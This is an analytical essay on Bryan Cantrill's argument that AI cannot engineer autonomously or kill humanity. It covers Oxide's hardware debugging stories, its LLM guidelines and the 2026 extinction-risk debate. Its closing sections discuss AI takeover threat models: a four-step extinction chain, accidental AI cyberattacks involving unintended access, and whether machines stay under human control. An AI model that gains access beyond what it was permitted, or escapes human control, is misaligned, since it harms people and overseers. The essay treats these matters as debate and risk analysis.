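For the third premise, Cantrill drew on Oxide's experience. He said that a new computer with its own network switch and software is hard to build, but surely simpler than a new bioweapon. He described several faults, any one of which would have left the company with nothing to sell.

The earliest problem was on Oxide's first circuit board. The engineers powered up the processor, an AMD server chip, in the documented sequence. It should then have come out of reset, the state in which a chip waits before it runs its first instruction, but it sat idle for 1.25 seconds and restarted the power-on sequence. The engineers suspected the power supply, but it measured well, and the processor still reset after they improved it further.

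They began to change things that shouldn't have mattered. The processor has a pin for a keyboard's reset signal, which a rack server doesn't need, and AMD had said to leave it unconnected. An engineer soldered a wire from the pin to ground, but it made no difference.

After several weeks they found the fault in the voltage regulator, the chip that controls the processor's power. As its workload changes, a processor signals the regulator to change the voltage, and the regulator is supposed to send a message back when it has done so. Oxide's regulator set the voltage correctly, but a firmware bug kept it from sending the message, so the processor stopped waiting and restarted. AMD's testing tool, which plugs into the processor's socket, measured the voltage but didn't check for the message, so the board had passed every test. New firmware for the regulator fixed the problem.

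Cantrill tells this story as one about persistence and desperation. The team had good documentation, a good tool and a sensible theory, but was still stuck. In *Andreessen's Folly*, a talk at the trading firm Jane Street in late 2025, he added that Renesas, which made the regulator, had already fixed the bug, and that its engineer said Oxide should have got in touch much sooner. Oxide had wanted to rule out its own mistakes first, so the team spent weeks soldering to discover something it might have learned from an email.

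The network card was less predictable. A server communicates with its network card over PCIe, a connection made of parallel lanes, and at every start the two ends have to tune each lane before it can carry data. On some starts a few lanes failed or ran at the wrong speed, and on others all of them worked. Since Oxide had removed the BIOS, its own code set up the connection, and the engineers could keep changing that code to look for a pattern. They also decoded the processor's record of each attempt and learned where the tuning was failing, but not why.

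Eventually they found that the card always worked if they reset it twice. One reset should be enough, but the BIOS in ordinary servers has been sending two for several generations, probably to support some forgotten device from the 1980s or 1990s. The second reset had been hiding a flaw in the card. Its manufacturer, Chelsio, confirmed that the flaw was 19 years old.

Cantrill argued that a superintelligent being would never have suggested the second reset, because by any sensible reasoning it shouldn't have helped. This is doubtful, since ordinary servers were already doing a second reset and a patient comparison with one could have revealed it. In the Jane Street talk he made fun of suppliers who blame every fault on Oxide's departures from the standard design, but in this case they would have been right.

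The third fault was a manufacturing error. A small card called the Sharkfin connects each drive to the server, and when a new version arrived, the drives didn't appear. The cards responded over a slow control connection but not over PCIe. The old version had worked and the drawings had hardly changed. Everyone suspected their own work, including the engineer who had laid out the board. Then they inspected a card and found an inverter where the design called for an AND gate, a different kind of logic chip. Somebody at the factory had loaded the wrong reel into the machine that places components. Finding this took about 80 minutes, and the manufacturer reworked some 1,200 cards in about 96 hours.

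The lesson here is teamwork and the need to look at the physical object. Cantrill asked on the podcast how an AI would ever debug such a problem. An AI couldn't have debugged it from the design files, which were correct, but a photograph of the card might have been enough.

His fourth case, which illustrated curiosity, was data corruption that occurred while Oxide's machines were installing their software. The engineers added checks and found corruption everywhere. Someone with a little less expertise than the others was the one who pointed out that the bad addresses looked similar. That led them to a memory mapping left over from early in startup, which was causing the kernel to copy incoming data to the wrong place.

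Cantrill said the breakthrough in these cases was often something that "shouldn't" have worked. That is true of the second reset but not of the regulator, where the odd experiments failed and an ordinary bug fix solved the problem. He is more convincing when he says that the faults tended to appear where one company's part met another's, so nobody could have found them by studying either part alone.

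Oxide explicitly hires for these qualities, and Cantrill finds the idea of choosing engineers by a test score comical. In *Notes from Bryan Cantrill's "Intelligence is not Enough"*, Nielsen highlighted Cantrill's question of why people talk about superintelligence but never about "super teamwork". Part of the answer is that people who fear superintelligence usually use the word to mean a general ability to get things done in the world, which would include persisting and working with others. By that definition, Cantrill has shown only that the kind of intelligence measured by exams is not enough.

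### Odds, a pause and existing law

People in this debate often state their "p(doom)", the probability they give to catastrophe. Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, had suggested 5 per cent, the same figure as in the tweet. Cantrill wrote in his slides that the number came with "zero methodology". On the podcast he discussed a survey in which, as he remembered it, half of AI researchers saw a 10 per cent chance that AI would destroy humanity. He objected to people doing arithmetic on such answers and calling the result the risk. He's right that a survey measures what researchers believe. But his own description of the risk as "de minimis" is also an estimate, and he had no method for it either. He instead demanded that the other side describe, step by step, how AI would destroy humanity.

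He took the subject seriously partly because of what frightened people might do. He said a pause would necessarily be "brazenly authoritarian", because it would restrict what a computer program may do and so violate what many people regard as natural rights. This objection applies less to the pause proposed in the open letter, which asked companies to stop voluntarily, with governments stepping in if they refused, and covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. Training such a system took a large data centre full of specialised chips, which a government could inspect without policing what ordinary programmers write.

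Cantrill also pleaded with people to stop talking about bombing data centres, complaining that such talk escalates and was "scaring the children". He didn't say whose words he had in mind, but the best-known example is Yudkowsky's article in Time, which called for a worldwide ban and said governments should be willing to enforce it by destroying a rogue data centre from the air. Yudkowsky was describing what states might do under an international agreement, not urging readers to attack anybody.

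Cantrill did accept some risks from AI, which he called mundane. He said it would worsen racism, economic dislocation and other problems that people have always had. On the podcast he gave the example of a bank that lets a language model reject a loan application and can't explain why. Leventhal added the models' enormous energy use to the list. To address these risks, Cantrill wanted governments to enforce and extend existing rules, such as those on bioweapons research and self-driving cars. He told listeners who still feared extinction that they should want the same thing.

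Cantrill developed the point that November in his essay *What punch cards teach us about AI risk* (2023), which drew on Edwin Black's book *IBM and the Holocaust*, a history of how the Nazis used IBM's tabulating machines. IBM rented out the machines and was the only company that made cards for them. Each card could be used for only one calculation, so the business was extremely profitable. Black is clear that the Holocaust would have happened without IBM, but also that the Nazis depended on its equipment to manage information. Just after the invasion of Poland, IBM's German subsidiary wanted some advanced machines from annexed Austria, and Thomas Watson, who ran IBM, held out for a while. Cantrill stresses that Watson did this to get full ownership of the subsidiary, not on principle.

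Cantrill blamed the people who supplied and used tabulators, so he didn't think anyone should have stopped the machines' development in the 1920s and 1930s. For the same reason, he called the fear that AI will destroy humanity by itself "worse than nonsense", because it distracts from what people may do with AI. He criticized the "effective accelerationists", a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, just as harshly, and thought the absurdity of banning programs had helped create the movement. He wrote that anyone who follows a chatbot's instructions for a bioweapon is already breaking the law, and that the state should enforce that law.

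His own example shows how that can fail. In 1943 Harold Carter, investigating IBM for the US Treasury, found ample proof that the company had broken the law against trading with the enemy. But Watson had done so much for the Allied war effort that nobody could prosecute him, and the government didn't enforce the law against a company it needed. Someone who wants new controls on AI companies could cite the same case.

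The essay also says that the United Nations should have destroyed the radio transmitters that helped to organise the genocide in Rwanda. So Cantrill accepts force against machines that help people commit mass murder, but he disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether a comparable reason exists to act against a data centre.

### Shapira's reply

More than a year after the talk, Shapira (2025) spent 65 minutes going through it in *Superintelligent AI vs. Real-World Engineering*, an episode of the podcast Doom Debates published on 31 January. Shapira was by then a volunteer with PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, and has since put the chance of doom at 50 per cent. In the episode's description, Shapira summarises Cantrill's case as the claim that engineering in the physical world is too complex for any AI to do better than a human team, and writes, "I completely disagree."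 The longest chapter, at nearly fifteen minutes, is about regulation and authoritarianism.

Cantrill's own stories show weaknesses in the engineering argument. When documentation is wrong, somebody has to run an experiment, but a human doesn't necessarily have to direct it. A program could suggest grounding a pin, read the result and suggest another test, and it wouldn't get discouraged in the third week. If resilience matters because it keeps engineers testing, a program that keeps suggesting tests meets that need, whether or not it feels anything.

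Cantrill's best answer is that there are endless things to try, and that curiosity and desperation help people choose among them. He imagined a technician at Oxide soldering and unsoldering parts on ChatGPT's instructions, and thought it would be entertaining for half an hour, until everyone realised they were making no progress. That was a reasonable guess about one product in June 2023, but the fourth premise is about computer programs in general.

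Cantrill often points out that programs have no hands, and he illustrates this with another story. Before it had trouble with its lanes, the Chelsio network card wouldn't start at all, though every signal was within specification. The engineers removed parts from a working card until it broke, and learned that one resistor, documented as 1,000 ohms, had to be 499. Someone had to do that work by hand, but an AI with money could pay people to do it, much as Oxide pays a manufacturer to build its boards. Some people had suggested giving the AI a credit card and letting it order a circuit board online. Cantrill replied that this might work for a simple board with two or four layers but not for one of Oxide's, and that even a perfect board would still have had the faulty regulator.

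His better reply is a story from his time at Sun, where one disk in a pack of 48 identical ones was far slower than the rest. A colleague suggested going to look at it. Cantrill thought this was a dumb idea but went along, and they found that the screws had worked loose and the disk was vibrating badly. People who are paid only to follow instructions may not bother to go and look. They might also rebel. Cantrill thought an AI that depended on humans for its parts and firmware would be absurdly easy to sabotage, and said he would gladly join the rebellion. This assumes that workers know who their work is for, and people who solder boards for a living often don't.

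Biology is the biggest gap in Cantrill's argument. He said he couldn't speak to building new bioweapons, but, reasoning from computers, he assumed it must be harder. It may well be, but not in the same way. On the podcast he explained why one wrong line of code can stop a machine from starting, as had happened the day before the engineers merged DTrace into Solaris. Digital systems, he said, "are not biological systems. They're not approximate." One wrong part may stop a computer from working, while a virus can tolerate many small errors and still spread, copying itself as it does. By his own account, then, the brittleness that nearly killed Oxide may not protect anyone from a pathogen.

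Cantrill can still answer that biology is difficult too. Experiments on living things are slow, and the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. A weapon that killed millions would still be far from killing everyone, because the survivors would change how they lived and work on a defence. How much that would protect them depends on the pathogen, and Cantrill doesn't claim to know.

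## Working with language models and answering extinction warnings, 2024 to 2026

While Cantrill was arguing that AI would not kill everyone, he was also working out how engineers should use it. In January 2024 he and Leventhal invited Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, onto *Oxide and Friends* to discuss language models that anyone can download and run. An op-ed had just called for regulating such models as "uniquely dangerous", and Willison (2024) thought its argument was very poor. He returned for the show's predictions episodes in 2025 and 2026. The term "Deep Blue", mostly Leventhal's idea, also came out of the podcast in early 2026. It describes the dread many programmers feel as AI moves into their work, and is also the name of the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

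### Oxide's rules for using models

By December 2025 Oxide had published guidelines, *Using LLMs at Oxide*, which Willison (2025) credited to Cantrill and recommended as thoughtful. The company has since revised them.

Oxide judges each use of a model by five of its values, in order of priority: responsibility, rigour, empathy, teamwork and urgency. Urgency comes last because Oxide thinks the speed of models has led too many organisations to put speed ahead of everything else. Responsibility comes first because nobody can hold a model to account, so the person who uses it must answer for what it produces. In 2025 Cantrill also gave a Monktoberfest talk on how accountability shapes the systems people build (Cantrill, 2025, *Trust as Infrastructure*).

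The rules are loosest for reading. Employees may ask a model to summarise a document or answer questions about a chip's specification, as long as the company that runs the model won't train on what they upload. They may use a model to help assess job applications, but must still read the applications themselves. If they use one for research, they must follow its citations to the original sources. Oxide has seen such research describe Oxide products that don't exist.

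The rules for writing are much stricter. Writing normally takes more work than reading, so readers keep trying to understand a difficult passage because they can assume its writer understood it. If a model wrote it, perhaps nobody did. Oxide therefore bans using models to write its blog posts, press releases and social media posts. Before publishing anything, employees run it through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which should classify it as entirely human-written. Employees may use a model to inform or edit emails and comments on colleagues' code, but not to write them. They may use one to draft documentation and detailed answers to customers' tenders, where readers care whether the text is correct and not who wrote it, but a person has to check the result.

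Oxide has softened its position on disclosing the use of language models. In March, *Using LLMs at Oxide* (Nielsen, 2026) quoted Cantrill as writing that people who volunteer that a model produced their work are implicitly distancing themselves from responsibility for it. The current version says only that this may happen in some contexts. This weaker claim is easier to defend, because telling a colleague that a model wrote some code can also help them decide what to check.

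Oxide considers language models "amazingly good at writing code", but wants engineers to take more care with code that is closer to the product it ships. Engineers must review a model's code themselves before asking a colleague to. Once the colleague has commented, they shouldn't have the model rewrite it all, because the colleague would have to start over. They also shouldn't come to need a model to understand their own system, and Oxide compares engineers who do to geese being force-fed complexity.

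Debugging was central to Cantrill's 2023 argument, in which he asked how an AI would ever debug a hardware fault like the one in Oxide's drive cards. In its later guidelines, Oxide expects little help from models with such work. Employees may consult a model about a difficult fault as long as they keep working on it with colleagues, but they shouldn't rely on the model. Oxide nevertheless mentions that models have diagnosed problems on I2C, a simple connection between chips, from just a screenshot of an oscilloscope, an instrument that plots voltage over time.

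Oxide encourages employees to use language models but doesn't require it, and it tells those who avoid them not to shame those who use them. It also refuses to give a model a human persona, because a name and a voice make a model seem able to take responsibility when it can't.

### Laziness, jobs and a prediction

Larry Wall, the creator of the programming language Perl, listed the virtues of a programmer as laziness, impatience and hubris. In *The peril of laziness lost*, published on 12 April, Cantrill (2026) called laziness the most profound of the three. A lazy programmer thinks hard about a problem now to save work later, and so arrives at a simple design that other people can build on. "Work costs nothing to an LLM," Cantrill wrote, so nothing pushes it to simplify. It will keep adding code to whatever is already there, and systems will get "larger, not better" unless somebody intervenes.

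His example was Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, who had boasted of producing 37,000 lines of code a day with models. Cantrill noted that all of DTrace comes to about 60,000 lines. DTrace had taken three engineers nearly two years, but at Tan's rate it would take less than two days. A Polish software engineer known as Gregorein then examined what Tan had built and found that a single load brought in several sets of testing code, a beginner's sample application, a text editor and eight versions of the same logo, one of which was an empty file.

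Cantrill accepts that every fault in the enthusiast's website was fixable, and one website doesn't show that models can't simplify. Keles agreed with the essay in a reply the next day and pointed out that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to introduce a separate command, `/simplify`, to make its model tidy up afterwards. This supports Cantrill's point that models don't simplify unprompted, but it also suggests that people can supply some of the missing laziness by typing a command. Knowing when the result is simple enough is harder, and still requires someone to understand the system.

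The complaint also differed from Cantrill's 2023 argument that programs couldn't engineer on their own because they had no drive. He was now describing programs that produced more software than anyone needed and had no sense of when to stop.

He was optimistic about AI that spring when he talked to Ken Rimple and Charity Majors on o11ycast's *Ep. #89, Software Is the Killer App for AI with Bryan Cantrill*. He compared it to open source, which had made software so much cheaper to develop that companies such as Google and Facebook became possible. He recommended asking Claude to explain a change to an operating system's kernel, not to write it, and liked that people could ask it basic questions they would be embarrassed to ask a colleague. He wasn't worried about programmers' jobs. He said that someone whose job is putting out kitchen fires should welcome a thousand kitchens in every home.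 When companies blamed layoffs on AI, he thought they had hired too many people.

Cantrill said that a couple of years earlier he had predicted "AI doomerism" and p(doom) would drop out of the language, and that they more or less had. He said people now worried about whether junior engineers would find work. Majors called the belief in catastrophe a religion, and he agreed. His daughter had found it hilarious that adults were afraid of something with no arms or legs, and he thought her reaction was more insightful than it might seem. But he accepted that people can turn AI into a weapon, and said there were safety and regulatory concerns "we should have about that".

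In the same conversation he remarked that you learn more about the present than the future from predictions. He and other kernel engineers used to meet around New Year to make predictions, and they never foresaw anything like cloud computing. His prediction about p(doom) held until September.

### Open models and bioweapons

Willison returned to *Oxide and Friends* in late July 2026 for the episode *The Open Weight Revolution*. An open-weight model is one whose maker publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that others can run it on their own machines. Willison (2026) wrote that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had just proved competitive with the best closed models, and that almost every big name in AI had signed public letters about open weights and American leadership. The three also discussed a recent series of accidental cyberattacks, including one involving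 OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website where people share models.

Cantrill was most exasperated by the warning that a model could give somebody a biological weapon. "Like, how?" he asked. Willison quoted him as wanting to hear from a biologist, or anyone with experience of bioweapons, because the warning "leaves so much to the imagination that we insert with fear." The request was reasonable, since Cantrill had admitted in 2023 that he couldn't speak to bioweapons himself.

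Some biologists had already responded to it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT has warned since 2023 that chatbots could help people with no training obtain a pandemic virus. But he is warning about people misusing AI to cause mass death, which is very different from AI killing every human. His warning is also consistent with Cantrill's demand that governments enforce the law on bioweapons.

### The resignation and the prank

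On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduced the post, with a count of 169 million views, and a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Bremmer was presumably counting only Coxon's time at Anthropic.

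Other researchers had left AI companies over safety but attracted far less attention. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) suggested that the year's events had since made people more receptive to such warnings. These events included the Hugging Face incident and a breakthrough by OpenAI on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

Coxon also gave a probability of more than 10 per cent that AI would "kill all humans" in the next decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed.

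Cantrill (2026) replied on 13 September with a confession in *The contagion of fear*. Late one night in his first year at university, he and some other students were in the computer science lab, sneering at how little most people understood about technology. They wondered whether the humanities students next door would believe that a virus was spreading through their computers. So they went into a room full of people writing term papers, announced that a virus had escaped from the lab, and told everyone to eject their floppy disks.

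People screamed, switched off their computers, pulled out cables and ran from the room. The pranksters tried to explain that it was a joke, but some students didn't believe them, and others were furious. It was the week before final exams, and those who had switched off their computers had lost work. The next morning the facilities director made each prankster write a letter of apology in two copies, one to send and one for his drawer. He warned them that if anything like it happened again, they would have to find another university. When Cantrill graduated, the director made a point of handing the letter back.

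Cantrill told the story because he had never seen technologists spread fear as irresponsibly as they now did about extinction. The public can't understand every technology and has to trust specialists, so a specialist's alarm spreads faster than any evidence that follows it. He thought Coxon had probably picked up the fear from somebody else. As more experts come to share it, their number also begins to look like evidence.

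This is a good reason not to count Hubinger's agreement as a second, independent measurement. But the prank is a poor comparison, because Cantrill knew there was no virus, whereas he accepts that Coxon is sincerely afraid. A closer comparison would be a student who believed a virus was loose and shouted before checking. We would judge that student by how good their reasons were and how much harm waiting would have caused.

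Cantrill's main demand was that people who announce a 10 per cent chance of extinction give reasons for it. He quoted Carl Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and argued that the public doesn't have to disprove them. Coxon had mentioned "hacking critical infrastructure" and "extinction-level bioweapons" without explaining how either would kill everyone. Cantrill objected that Coxon was no expert on infrastructure, bioweapons or extinction. That is fair, but Cantrill isn't an expert on those subjects either, and he said nothing about Hubinger's qualifications. Hubinger works on whether AI systems do what their makers intend, which is at least part of the subject.

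He limited his rebuttal to his own field, which he called narrow. He repeated his 2023 point that engineering takes human character as well as intelligence, but this time he put more weight on the physical world. Robots today can't do the physical work that people who fear extinction say they will do, and he saw no sign that they would be able to in time to fit the prediction. More generally, he wrote that digital systems have only as much agency in the physical world as humans permit, because they run on machines that people built to stay under human control.

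Willison linked to the essay the next day and presented it alongside the bioweapons remarks from July. Cantrill published another essay on 27 September, which Mastodon user SamuelJohnson (2026) shared as "a reflection on AI doomerism", adding that people who predict utopia are just as foolish.

### The evidence of 2026

Some of the best evidence against Cantrill's 2023 argument comes from his own company, which rates language models highly as programmers in its guidelines. Tan's website, though flawed, also shows that a model with no drive of its own can produce a lot of software.

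This weakens the last premise of the 2023 talk, that programs lack what engineering requires. Even if models have no willpower or curiosity, they can do part of an engineer's work. It doesn't overturn the conclusion that AI "cannot engineer autonomously", because at Oxide a person still reviews the code and is responsible for the result. Cantrill's hardware stories also still support his argument, since Oxide's engineers spent weeks on the faulty voltage regulator, and reading one screenshot is a much easier test. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't count against him either, because he argued that intelligence isn't enough, not that programs can't have it.

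Cantrill's firmest statement about robots concerned what they can do today, but he was answering a claim about the next ten years. He offered only his impression for that period, which was that robots weren't on course to arrive in time.

Not all of his earlier impressions of AI have lasted. In 2023 he thought that following ChatGPT's instructions for soldering would be good for half an hour's entertainment. Oxide's guidelines now call models "surprisingly helpful" at debugging, though they add that this may be only because expectations were so low. This is a reason to be cautious about predicting what robots will be unable to do in 2036, although helping an engineer debug is different from doing the work with robot hands.

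His argument about permission is hardest to reconcile with events of the summer before he wrote the essay. The cyberattacks he discussed with Leventhal and Willison in July were accidental, and within days Anthropic had what Willison called its own "embarrassing cyber incident".

Humans permitted even these attacks in the sense that they built and ran the software, but nobody decides to allow an accident. If "permit" includes every mistake that gives a program access, Cantrill's statement is true but not very reassuring. He knows from his work on servers' management computers how access to software can become control of a machine.

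Cyberattacks are also relevant to the first premise of the 2023 talk, that an AI would have to make weapons, because an attack on a power grid or water system would use equipment that already exists. But an accidental cyberattack is very different from a deliberate attack on a power grid, and even more different from killing everyone.

None of this justifies putting the chance of extinction at 10 per cent. Suppose extinction requires four steps: an AI system pursues a goal that involves killing people, it gets the means to do so, humans fail to stop it, and nobody survives. The chance of all four is the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps. If each is 30 per cent, the product is about 0.8 per cent, and if each is 80 per cent, it is about 41 per cent. For the product to be 10 per cent, each would have to be about 56 per cent.

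Nobody has measured any of these four numbers, and a model's skill at writing code can't substitute for any of them. The accidental cyberattacks are relevant to the second step because they involved unintended access, but they don't give a probability for it. The last step is the hardest to estimate, and neither the code nor the cyberattacks provide any evidence about it.

Cantrill is therefore right that Coxon and Hubinger owe the public a better account of their figure. But without the missing numbers, nobody can calculate that the risk is negligible, as he called it in 2023. Even without such a calculation, the security experts in Hall (2026), *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, argued that the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight, not panic.
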